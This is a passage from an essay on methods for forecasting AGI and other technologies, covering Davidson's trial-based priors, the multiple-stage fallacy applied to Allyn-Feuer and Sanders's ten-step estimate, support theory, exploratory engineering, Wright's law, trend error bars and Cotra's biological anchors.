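### Successes chosen with hindsight

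We remember flight and spaceflight because they succeeded, and the periods in the table end in the years when they did. The calculation therefore can't show that the method works. It would have given the same 13% chance to any project with the same inputs in 1850, including ones that people have since abandoned or are still working on. If the method is accurate, about 13 in 100 such projects should have succeeded by 1903.

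A proper test of the formula would list ambitious technologies that people were predicting or pursuing at some past date and check how many arrived. Davidson suggests using the things that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, but leaves this to future work. Until someone runs the test, we can say that the formula makes its assumptions clear, but not that its forecasts are well calibrated.

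### Choosing the reference class

The result depends mainly on *N*, and *N* depends on the reference class. In 1850, an admirer of Cayley might have put the aeroplane in the same class as the steamship and the telegraph, which inventors struggled with for decades before getting them to work, while a sceptic might have put it with perpetual motion machines. Moving from 1/100 to 1/3,000 changes the estimate for flight by a factor of about 15.

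No rule settles such disputes, but some reference classes are better than others. A useful class includes failures as well as successes, and its members resemble the new case in ways that affect how hard it is. Perpetual motion is a poor comparison for flight because conservation of energy rules it out, while birds showed that no such law rules out flight. The human brain similarly suggests that AGI is physically possible. "Inventions that sound wild" is a poor class for the same reason that the absurdity heuristic is a poor guide.

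How much a technology would change society is a less obvious guide to how hard it is to build, though Davidson thinks it is somewhat informative. One reason to agree is that people have strong incentives to build valuable technologies, so they would probably have built an easy one already. But the class of transformative technologies contains perhaps two examples, and both were long, gradual changes rather than single inventions.

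Broad classes also distinguish poorly between goals of different difficulty. In 1956, computer scientists were trying to build both a program that could play chess like a grandmaster and one that could do everything a person can. Both belonged to the class of feasible technologies that a serious field was trying to build. With *N* = 300, each would have had a 12% chance of arriving by 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Anyone could have guessed that chess was easier, but only by thinking about the tasks themselves. Davidson accepts that his method may not respond to small changes in the definition of AGI, and that even for large changes the adjustment is subjective.

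He addresses this by using several classes and checking whether they give roughly similar values. The four he chose all allow values between about 1/1,000 and 1/130, which is somewhat reassuring. But he says he chose them because he could extract numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant, and he used his own judgement about each. Their agreement may partly reflect that judgement.

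### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

Some critics reject the idea of a series of trials with the same chance of success. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb, because they had no source of current and no good vacuum pump. By the middle of the nineteenth century, several people had made bulbs that worked badly. On this view, the chance of success is practically zero until the prerequisites exist and then rises steeply, so it makes no sense to ask for the chance of success on the "first trial", let alone to use it for every later year.

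This is mostly right as a description of how inventions happen. Nobody was going to fly an aeroplane with the engines of 1852, however hard they tried. The trial model fits best in the last stage of a search, as when Thomas Edison's laboratory tested thousands of plant fibres to find a filament that would last. Each fibre had a small chance of working, and the failures did not make the next one much more likely to succeed.

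Davidson admits the assumption is unrealistic, but thinks it does little harm when the forecaster does not know how far along the work is. He compared his model with versions in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. In those versions, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After about 50 years of effort, the two kinds of model gave yearly chances within about a factor of two of each other.

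This agreement holds only if both models give the same chance of success in the first 100 years and the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. Someone in 1850 who knew that no engine was light enough knew that a step was missing. She should have given the 1850s a lower chance than the formula does and, if she expected engines to improve, given a later period a higher one. The formula's total for the half-century might still have been reasonable.

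So the critics have good reason not to use the method for the next year or two, or for a technology whose remaining obstacles we understand well, but less reason to reject it as a rough starting point for forecasts over several decades. We can also drop the phrase "first trial", since a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to even odds of success within 299 years of effort.

### Alchemy as a check

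We should test any method that gives AGI a few percent on a project that deserves a probability of practically zero, such as the alchemists' centuries of attempts to turn lead into gold. Suppose they began around AD 300 and every year since then counts as a failed trial. With *N* = 300, the chance of success in the next 50 years is 50/2,049, or 2.4%, which is far too high for turning lead into gold by chemical means.

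Davidson replies that alchemy calls for different inputs. It started much earlier than AGI research, a forecaster should give much more initial weight to the goal being impossible, and hardly anyone still works on it. The lack of workers alone makes a large difference if we count research instead of years. Suppose that the next 50 years add only 1% to all past work on alchemy. If one year's trial is the ordinary 4.3% growth in research, those 50 years count as about a quarter of a trial, and the chance of success falls below 0.1% however we weight the past.

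A stronger reason for the low number is that lead and gold differ in their atomic nuclei, which chemical reactions don't change. Physicists have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold in particle accelerators, but the process cost far more than the gold was worth. The near-zero prior therefore applies to making gold chemically and to making it at a profit, and it rests on physics and economics rather than on the long record of failure.

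The check also shows how much the method depends on common sense. Davidson openly adjusts his inputs when they lead to results he finds unreasonable. There is nothing wrong with this, but it makes his sensible answer about alchemy only weak evidence that his answer about AGI is right.

### The same calculation in 2026

By 2026 there had been 70 years without AGI. With *N* = 300 and calendar years as trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 is now 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2% when Davidson made his calculation. Most of this fall comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen. The six further failures also lower the yearly chance slightly, from 1/364 to 1/370. Davidson calculated in advance that his central estimate for 2036, which uses his full weighted average, would also drop, from 8% to 4.6%, if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

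The calculation leaves out what AI systems learned to do in those years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The calendar-year model counts each of those years as a failure, just as it would have if researchers had learned nothing.

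Counting trials by computing power does not solve the problem, because every increase so far still counts as another failed trial, no matter how much better the resulting system was. The estimate would rise if computing power kept growing at its recent speed, since the next decade would then contain many more trials. According to Sarma and colleagues, developers have increased the computing used to train leading systems by a factor of four to six a year since 2010. Fourfold annual growth amounts to about 4,100-fold in six years, while Davidson's cautious scenario allowed for only about 2,200-fold in the sixteen years to 2036.

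Davidson deliberately left out evidence about progress. He wanted to know what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only, each year, what resources the field had and that nobody had built AGI yet. In 2021 he thought the missing evidence should lower the estimate for the next few years, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. That reason has since become much weaker, and by 2026 leaving the evidence out probably makes the estimate too low.

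Sarma and colleagues treat the method more as a check on other forecasts than as a forecast itself. Models built on the details of AI development may all share the same mistake, and a base rate from other technologies gives an independent comparison. They also note that the method usually gives later dates than those models. Their summary puts the method's central estimates between the 2030s and mid-century, but this is earlier than Davidson's figures support. His central estimate is only a 20% probability by 2100, and even his aggressive estimate is only 35%.

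A forecaster who starts from this method's prior needs only fairly modest evidence to reach even odds. Moving from 2.6% to even odds takes a Bayes factor of about 37, compared with about 1,000 from a prior of 0.1%. The evidence has to come from what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. A forecaster who chose a high first-trial probability because recent AI impressed her cannot count that evidence again.

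## Multiplying the probabilities of many steps

A forecaster can also reach a near-zero probability by analysing the technology itself. In 1850 she might have listed what powered flight by 1910 would need: a light enough engine, a wing with enough lift, a frame to hold it, an efficient propeller, balance, steering, a way to take off, a way to land, a pilot who survives long enough to learn, and someone to pay for the work. None of these sounds hopeless, but if she gives each of the ten a 60% chance and multiplies, she gets 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%.

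The result is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. With ten steps, the product is 0.6% at 60% per step, 2.8% at 70%, 11% at 80% and 35% at 90%. A forecaster who gives every step 90% rather than 60% therefore ends up with a probability nearly sixty times as high.

The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. For three steps,

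P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The formula is a theorem, but a forecaster can misapply it by using the chance of each step on its own instead of its chance given that the earlier steps succeeded. This makes no difference if the ten steps are independent. But if they all depend on a single cause, so that they always succeed or fail together, the chance of all ten is the same as the chance of one, 60%.

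Some of the steps to flight were connected in this way. The Wrights' work with gliders and a wind tunnel gave them a good wing, balance, steering and a practised pilot. A team with a well-balanced glider would almost certainly have a practised pilot too, because nobody could have developed the glider without flying it.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied the method to AI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest seeking arguments about AGI by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can "quickly and affordably" train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" for no more than about what a human worker costs. The paper calls this "transformative AGI", a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI. It excludes superhuman systems that cost too much to replace workers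 and cheap ones with large gaps in their abilities.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots on a large scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
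| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The steps' probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%. For their product to be 10% instead of 0.4%, that mean would have to be 79%, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider unreasonably high.

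Their doubt is mainly about the date and the breadth of the definition. They give transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. In an online discussion of the paper, Sanders guessed about 3% by 2053, since ten more years would help a great deal with building chip factories and learning from slow, expensive feedback in the real world. He also agreed that AGI in a looser sense is far more likely by 2043 than transformative AGI. Quoting the 0.4% as the chance of "AGI by 2043" therefore applies the probability of a narrow event to a much broader one.

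Other forecasters still disagree sharply with them. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one forecaster's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was January 2035, as of January 2026. That definition leaves out robots and the $25 limit, so both forecasts could in principle be right. But someone who accepted both would have to believe that, if such AI arrived by 2035, the world had less than a 1% chance of completing the remaining steps in the following eight years.

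### How the steps look in 2026

The evidence has changed most for the step about algorithms. The RAND review reported that the length of task AI agents can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it grew about twentyfold between the paper's publication in June 2023 and the end of 2025. A forecaster who gave this step 60% in 2023 should probably give it more now.

The step about learning has moved less. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure the gap are rather odd. In one, AI agents organise live events, and in another, AI managers run a real café and a real shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.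 A program can attempt a coding problem thousands of times a day and get immediate feedback on each attempt, while a café manager may wait weeks to learn that a supplier was a bad choice.

The cost of a fixed level of ability has fallen steeply. When GPT-4 launched in 2023, OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output. In 2024 it charged 60 cents for the same amount from GPT-4o mini, a smaller model of broadly similar ability. This makes 16% look too low, but it is hard to say by how much, because the step concerns the price of a system that can do nearly every job. The most capable models use much more computing on a hard task than the chatbots of 2023 did.

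The outlook for chips and power has also improved, since companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. It has improved less for robots. Several companies sell humanoid robots, but none of these machines can do the range of work that a plumber or a nurse does. None of the derailments has happened yet, but this changes the estimate little because most of the period is still to come. If the risk from war was spread evenly over the years to 2043, getting through the first three and a half raises the chance of avoiding it from 70% to about 75%.

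If a forecaster raises the probability for algorithms to 90%, for learning to 60% and for cost to 40%, and keeps the other seven figures, the product rises from 0.4% to 2.2%, which is low but no longer near zero. Even if she treats those three steps as certain, the product is only 10%. Anyone who puts the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 above 10% must disagree with the paper's figures for robots, chips or derailments, or think the steps are more closely connected than the paper's estimates reflect.

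### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to 1 in 64, or a little under 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures, Trump's chance of passing the last two was 25%, while prediction markets put it at about 75%.

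Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* used this case to argue that people should not forecast by multiplying stages at all, mainly because they fail to judge each stage as if the earlier ones had already happened. Silver knew the formula, but it is very hard to imagine having been surprised four times and judge the fifth stage from that position. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Silver's low starting number may have been reasonable, and that the clearer error was the implied 25% chance for a candidate who had already won so much.

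A simple model shows how large this error can be. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Trump is a weak candidate, who passes each stage with probability 40%, and a 20% chance that he is a strong one, who passes each with probability 90%. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, the figure Silver used. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so his chances at the six stages, each conditional on passing the ones before, are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. His chance of passing all six is therefore 11%, about seven times Silver's figure. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to what the markets gave. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that a forecaster can be right about the first stage and still badly misjudge the chance of passing all six.

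Yudkowsky also complains that people avoid extreme probabilities. For the markets to be right in March, Trump needed about a 90% chance at one remaining stage and 80% at the other, and a forecaster who has read about overconfidence may not dare to assign such high probabilities. If she never gives a stage more than 80%, listing 21 stages will bring her estimate for any event below 1%, even if the event is practically certain.

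Critics found related faults in the AGI estimate. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, one asked exactly what the 60% probability in the first step referred to. The section on algorithms seemed to him to cover everything that goes wrong in complicated projects, and later sections lowered the probability again to account for algorithms that would take too long to work. If the 60% already includes some of the risk of excessive cost, multiplying by 16% counts that risk twice.

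Another critic, in an exchange with Sanders, objected to the derailments. If cheap AGI, robots and chips all exist by 2043, then no pandemic in 2025 prevented them, so the risk of one should barely lower the forecast further. The derailment figures make more sense if the earlier steps are read as "would have succeeded without a disruption", but the paper also discusses dangers that arise because AGI already exists, such as engineered pandemics. The critic has a point, but removing all five derailments raises the answer only from 0.4% to 1.1%.

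More importantly, AI itself could speed up several steps. Capable AI could help to design cheaper chips, better robots and more efficient algorithms, so early success should raise the probabilities of later steps. In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, one of the paper's two writers replied that if an early AGI takes between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations to train, it cannot help to build the chips that will train it, though its predecessors, such as improved narrow AI, could help. This is a good answer about the hardware for the first AGI, but a weaker one about robots and running costs, which could improve after the first expensive AGI exists.

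### Steps that are not required

The formula gives the chance that everything on the list happens, which equals the chance of the outcome only if every item is necessary. The forecaster of 1850 might have included wheels under "a way to take off", but the Wrights' Flyer of 1903 had none. It took off from a rail and landed on skids.

In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky complains that people list what must go right and leave out the alternatives, which he calls a popular way of "driving down the apparent probability of just about anything". His main example is the physicist Enrico Fermi's low estimate for a nuclear chain reaction. The essayist Gwern explains the same mistake in *Technology Forecasting*. A critic asking whether a particular system might fail can stop after finding one weak part, but a forecaster has to ask whether any system would work, including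 ones with that part replaced or removed. The Manhattan Project's managers faced formidable obstacles with every method of producing the material for a bomb, so they pursued several in parallel.

Adding an alternative route to a step raises the final probability most when that step is unlikely. If the cost step has a 16% chance of success by one route and a 16% chance by a second, independent route, the chance that at least one works is 29%, which nearly doubles the final probability of transformative AGI. A second route for the depression step, which already has a 95% chance of success, would hardly change it.

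A list can also contain the same requirement several times. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* argues that an intelligence explosion is unlikely because five premises must all hold. Rapid self-improvement must be logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible, it must be the default result of building AGI, and it must happen quickly. The essay gives no numbers, but a reader who gives each premise a 50% chance and multiplies them gets about 3%. However, economic feasibility already implies physical and logical possibility. If it has a 50% chance, the first three premises together also have a 50% chance, and multiplying by 50% for each of the other two gives 12.5%.

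Gwern accepts arguments from necessary steps when a law of physics blocks every route or when all the routes share a bottleneck. As an example, he compares two ways to produce a heavily altered human genome. Repeated embryo selection requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there may be only one workable procedure for this. Writing a genome from scratch can use any of several methods for joining DNA, so a failure in one need not stop the work.

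The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that a forecaster can inflate a probability by listing many ways for something to happen. Twenty independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If the forecaster chose 5% only because a lower number seemed too dismissive, the true chance may be far below 64%.

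### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier ones. For example, he estimated the chance of the cryonics company going out of business assuming that society had not already collapsed. He had also looked for alternative routes and found none with a real chance. He admitted that his first version had left a 75% chance of failure for "other" reasons, which he later reduced, and that it is hard to imagine earlier surprises properly.

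Kaufman thinks the method is useful in general, because working through the steps counteracts the habit of underestimating how long and difficult a project will be. He points out that businesses routinely use it to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product. They multiply the share who click on it by the share of those who reach the checkout, and so on. This works much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can measure each share from thousands of past customers, and nobody has a comparable record for the steps to AGI. In a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, quoted by a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, a participant in a large forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

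People also judge a story more likely when details are added to it, a mistake that multiplying probabilities is meant to prevent. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment in which 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut funds to local governments than to support unwed mothers at all. This is impossible, because doing both includes supporting unwed mothers. The extra detail made the story sound more like Reagan. Similarly, a vivid year-by-year account of AI taking over the economy by 2035 can gain credibility from details that each make it less likely.

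There is a real bias on each side, and we can't tell from one election and one business practice which is larger for new technologies. The method is most trustworthy when there are few steps, each is clearly necessary, and someone has evidence about how likely each is if the earlier ones succeed. A sequence of steps need not produce tiny probabilities. Davidson's models with several steps in sequence gave results close to those of his simple one.

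### How the division of outcomes changes the answer

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend their approach with the example of a 20-sided die. Someone who thinks of a roll as "my number comes up" or "it doesn't" might start from 50%, while someone who thinks of the twenty faces starts from 5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that people who ask only whether AGI will come by 2043 also start too close to 50%, and that listing the many futures with partial progress corrects this. But we know that 5% is right for the die because its faces are alike, and we have no such knowledge about AGI.

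With the same knowledge of AI, a person can start from very different probabilities of success depending on how she lists the possible outcomes, and we have no way to tell which list is neutral. If she asks one yes-or-no question, she starts at 50%. If she gives equal probability to eleven outcomes, one for success and one for a first failure at each of the ten steps, she starts at 1 in 11, or 9%. If she treats each step as an even bet and multiplies, she starts at 1 in 1,024.

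Psychologists have measured this effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students for the probability that a person who had died had died of natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes the figure rose from 32% to 53% when the students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes one by one. Tversky and Koehler's explanation, called support theory, is that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves:

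judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for the alternative)

The support for a description is how strong the evidence for it seems, and breaking the description into parts tends to increase it. If success and failure seem equally well supported, the forecaster gives success a 50% probability. If listing obstacles then raises the support for failure by half, the probability of success drops to 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. Listing alternative routes to success tends to raise its probability in the same way.

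Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found that people's probability estimates lean towards an equal split among whatever categories the questioner provides. They think people start from equal shares and then adjust too little. The bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of ten conditional steps has a 90% chance of success, but this bias moves each estimate a quarter of the way towards 50%. She writes down 80% for each step, and the product falls from 35% to 11%. If she instead answered a single yes-or-no question about the whole outcome, the same bias would raise her estimate from 35% to about 39%.

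This is a reason to regroup the steps before trusting the product. Kaufman gives the example of someone who says there is a 50% chance of war, and also a 50% chance of war with each of two particular countries. Unless she expects to fight both or neither, her answers contradict each other and she has to decide which to change. A forecaster can likewise estimate the algorithms, learning and cost steps together as "affordable software that can do the work". If 20% seems right to her for that, but her estimates for the three steps multiply to 3.8%, she needs to revise at least one estimate.

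In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen gives each step a range of probabilities to avoid claiming more precision than he has. By the Singularity he means a sequence of steps proposed by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in which computers reach human intelligence, rapidly make themselves far more intelligent, and transform the world beyond recognition. Nielsen asks what a reasonable sceptic and a reasonable enthusiast could believe about each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

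| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| It rapidly improves itself | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| This transforms the world | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1.2–51% |

On the widest ranges, the two people differ by a factor of at most 9 on any one step, but by a factor of about 365 on the product. The moderate pair's products differ by a factor of more than 40. Nielsen considered both ends of the widest range extreme positions that take considerable effort to defend. He argued that a person would need some deep insight into how thought works to put the probability of human-level AI within a century at 1%, and he doubted anyone had such insight.

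A reader suggested another step between the last two, in which the superintelligent machines take an interest in the physical world instead of retreating into virtual ones. Nielsen replied that this changes nothing, since it only splits a probability he had already estimated. The reader answered that it would matter if Nielsen gave the new steps ranges similar to those of the old ones. With 20–90% for each half, the range for the divided step becomes 4–81%, and the sceptic's total falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500. Both are right. Splitting a step does not change the total if the probabilities of the new steps multiply to the original estimate, but giving every step a similar range lowers the total as steps are added.

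Another reader worried that such reasoning would give a substantial probability to any claim we know little about, such as a teacup in orbit. Nielsen thought a teacup orbiting the Earth was very unlikely, but much more likely than one in a million, because astronauts may carry personal items. He was willing to give a teapot orbiting Saturn a very low probability, because very few spacecraft have gone there, their engineers work to tight weight limits, and they would detect a hidden teapot when the craft adjusted its course.

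## What an analysis of fundamentals examines

Nielsen could give a teapot orbiting Saturn a very low probability because he knew some facts about spacecraft. He didn't need to list steps and multiply. Fundamental analysis uses the same kind of knowledge to forecast a technology, and an analyst can work through it as five questions:

1. Does a known law rule out the result, or only one design?
2. Does nature already do it?
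3. What quantity limits it, how much does it take, and how much do people have?
4. How fast is that quantity changing?
5. Who will pay?

The order matters because the later questions are pointless if a law rules out every design. Laws and natural examples help determine whether people can ever build the technology, and trends and budgets help estimate when they might.

### Laws and natural examples

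An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives it off at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work. The second law of thermodynamics sets this limit, 1 − 300/600, for every engine design, so we can reject a claim of 60% efficiency at those temperatures without examining the design.

Most arguments for impossibility are weaker than this. Newcomb's and Campbell's failed because they relied on a premise that a designer could change. A useful check is to ask whether physics imposes each premise. Finding no law against a technology shows much less than finding one, because something that physics allows, such as a bridge across the Atlantic, may still be far from being built.

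A natural example shows that something is possible even if nobody understands how it works. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and human brains show that general intelligence is. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which would cost about a third of a cent an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Human-level thought is therefore physically possible at far less than the $25 an hour in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list, although the first machines capable of it may cost far more.

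An existence proof shows only that something is possible under the conditions of the example. The Sun shows that fusing hydrogen releases energy, but it confines its fuel with the gravity of a mass 330,000 times the Earth's, and a cubic metre of its core produces only a few hundred watts. A fusion power station has to confine its fuel some other way and produce far more power per cubic metre. A natural example also doesn't indicate when people will build a machine that does the same thing. Birds had been flying for more than 100 million years before the Wright brothers flew their first aeroplane.

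### The limiting quantity

For flight, one limiting quantity was engine power per pound, and for spaceflight it was exhaust speed. The analyst has to compare how much the machine needs with how much people can supply, and the need depends on the design. The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower, or 9,000 watts, which is 30 times the roughly 300 watts a trained cyclist can keep up for a couple of hours. Human muscle can still power an aircraft of a different design. In 1979 Bryan Allen pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel. The aircraft weighed about 70 pounds without him, had a wing almost 98 feet across, and flew so slowly that it needed only about 300 watts in calm air.

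A shortfall in one design therefore proves little about the others. Since only one design has to work, a surplus in any of them proves much more, but the analyst still has to look for other obstacles. By 1897 Ader had a light enough engine, but he also needed a way to keep the machine level, which no calculation about engines would have revealed.

### Exploratory engineering

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for proposing machines that build objects molecule by molecule, developed a method he called exploratory engineering, which uses this asymmetry. The analyst designs a system that nobody can yet build, using only well-understood physics, to show that it is possible. Drexler explained the method's logic in *Nanosystems* (1992).

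An ordinary engineer works with narrow margins because she wants a design that a factory can make and a customer will buy. An exploratory engineer can accept a clumsy, oversized design as long as it is easy to analyse. He assumes an unfavourable value for each uncertain property, and if the design still works, the uncertainty doesn't matter.

Someone with Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation could have calculated in 1903 that a rocket could reach orbit. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, and hydrogen burning in oxygen can give an exhaust speed of at most 5.2 km/s. Suppose she assumed that real engines would manage only half of that, 2.6 km/s, and that tanks and engines would make up a fifth of each stage's own weight. If three stages each supplied a third of the speed, 3.13 km/s, each could carry about 12.5% of its starting mass as payload, counting any stages above it. Multiplying the three fractions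 gives 0.19%, so a 1,000-ton rocket would put 1.9 tons into orbit. Gagarin's rocket carried about nine times as much in proportion to its weight, so her estimate would have been much too low as a prediction, though sound as a lower bound.

The method cannot show that anyone will build the system, or when. It also cannot prove that the system is impossible, because failing to find a workable design does not prove that none exists.

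Drexler's own application also shows where the method is vulnerable, since generous margins protect only against the uncertainties that the designer thought of. He analysed bearings, gears and whole factories made of precisely placed atoms. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley objected that the "fingers" of such a machine would be too fat and too sticky to put individual atoms in the right places. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that ribosomes, which assemble proteins in every living cell, don't need them either. More than thirty years after the book, nobody has built one of the factories, so no experiment has confirmed that they are possible, though this does not refute the claim.

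### Who pays, and for what

The Wright brothers built their 1903 airplane for about $1,000, which the profits from their bicycle shop could cover. Landing people on the Moon cost the American government about $25 billion. Nobody landed there for more than half a century after December 1972, although all the necessary technology had already worked. Someone who proved in 1900 that spaceflight was possible would still have had to guess that governments would pay to develop large rockets, mainly as missiles.

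A committed budget raises the chance that a technology arrives soon, but it doesn't guarantee success. Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the War Department to build an airplane, and it crashed into the Potomac on both attempts to fly it in 1903. The lack of a budget today is weak evidence about whether a technology will arrive in later decades, because falling costs bring in new buyers.

### Wright's law

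In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who was not related to the brothers, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Many other products have followed the same pattern, now called Wright's law, with different percentages:

cost of the *n*th unit = cost of the first unit × *n*⁻ᵇ

For a 20% fall per doubling, *b* is about 0.32. If the first machine costs $1 million, the second costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $107,000. If a large market opens up at $100,000, the manufacturer reaches that price at about the 1,280th machine.

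The law gives a cost for each quantity, so predicting when a cost will be reached requires a forecast of production. If the manufacturer has built 100 machines and makes 100 more every year, it needs about 12 years. If it makes 100 next year and doubles its output each year after that, it needs less than four. Somebody also has to buy the expensive early machines, so who pays affects the speed of the trend as well as its starting point.

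Wright's law applies only after someone has built a first unit. In 1850 there was no cost curve for aeroplanes, only a record of engines getting lighter. The law's explanation for falling costs is also uncertain. Total output usually grows over time, so it is hard to tell whether costs fall because people gain experience or because technology improves anyway.

### Putting error bars on a trend

In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how far such a trend can be trusted. They used a simpler rule in which cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage each year. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a year in which cost falls less than average leaves all later costs higher than they would have been.

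Let *K* be the typical size of a shock, *m* the number of past yearly changes in the record, and *τ* the number of years ahead. In the simplest version of the model, the variance of the forecast error is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* inside the brackets comes from future shocks. The *τ*²/*m* comes from not knowing the true average rate, since a small mistake about the rate causes an error that grows every year.

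Suppose a product's cost has fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years, with shocks of about 15%, which is roughly the history of solar panels. Suppose also that the product becomes useful for a new purpose once its cost drops to a quarter of today's.

| Years ahead | Middle forecast, as a share of today's cost | 95% range | Chance that cost is below a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 30–123% | 0.7% |
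| 10 | 37% | 13–106% | 24% |
| 20 | 14% | 3–72% | 76% |

A forecaster with this record would be right to give the new use a near-zero chance within five years but badly wrong to give it the same chance within twenty, even though nothing in the example speeds up.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on the past records of 53 technologies. For each year, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with what happened. The errors were larger than the simplest version of the method predicted, because bad years tend to follow bad years. Once they allowed for this, the errors of very different technologies followed almost the same distribution. In the solar example, this correction widens the ten-year range from 13–106% to about 9–153%.

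For their test, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 that had not clearly improved. Their error bars therefore suit a technology with an established trend. They are little help in predicting whether a radical new technology will start to improve, or whether a product that doesn't exist yet will appear.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this approach to forecast transformative AI. She treated the computation needed to train an AI system, which learns by an enormous amount of trial and error, as the limiting quantity. She estimated how much computation the training would take, projected how much a developer could afford each year, and found the date when a developer could first afford enough.

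She based her estimates of the computation required on biology. A human brain may perform the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ operations, a low estimate of what it takes to produce a capable adult mind. At the other extreme, she estimated that animals' nervous systems had performed about 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to values in between, which came from estimates of the computation needed to train a brain-sized neural network with the methods of 2020. That amount is much higher if the system has to work for months before it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. She also gave a 10% chance that none of these amounts would be enough.

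A simplified version with round numbers close to hers shows how the dates are calculated. In 2025 a developer spends $1 billion on training, and each dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Better algorithms have cut the computation required to a quarter of its 2020 level, so the spending is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations at 2020 efficiency. If the price of computation and the amount required both halve every two and a half years, and spending doubles every two years, this figure grows about 2.5-fold a year.

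| Computation required (at 2020 efficiency) | Affordable in about |
|---|---|
| 10³¹ operations | 2035 |
| 10³⁴ operations | 2042 |
| 10³⁷ operations | 2054 |

The last date assumes that spending grows by only 3% a year after it reaches about 1% of American output, in the early 2040s. The method's main strength is that a thousandfold mistake about the requirement moves the date by only 7 to 12 years, as the table shows. Cotra spread her probability over all the anchors and got a median of about 2050.

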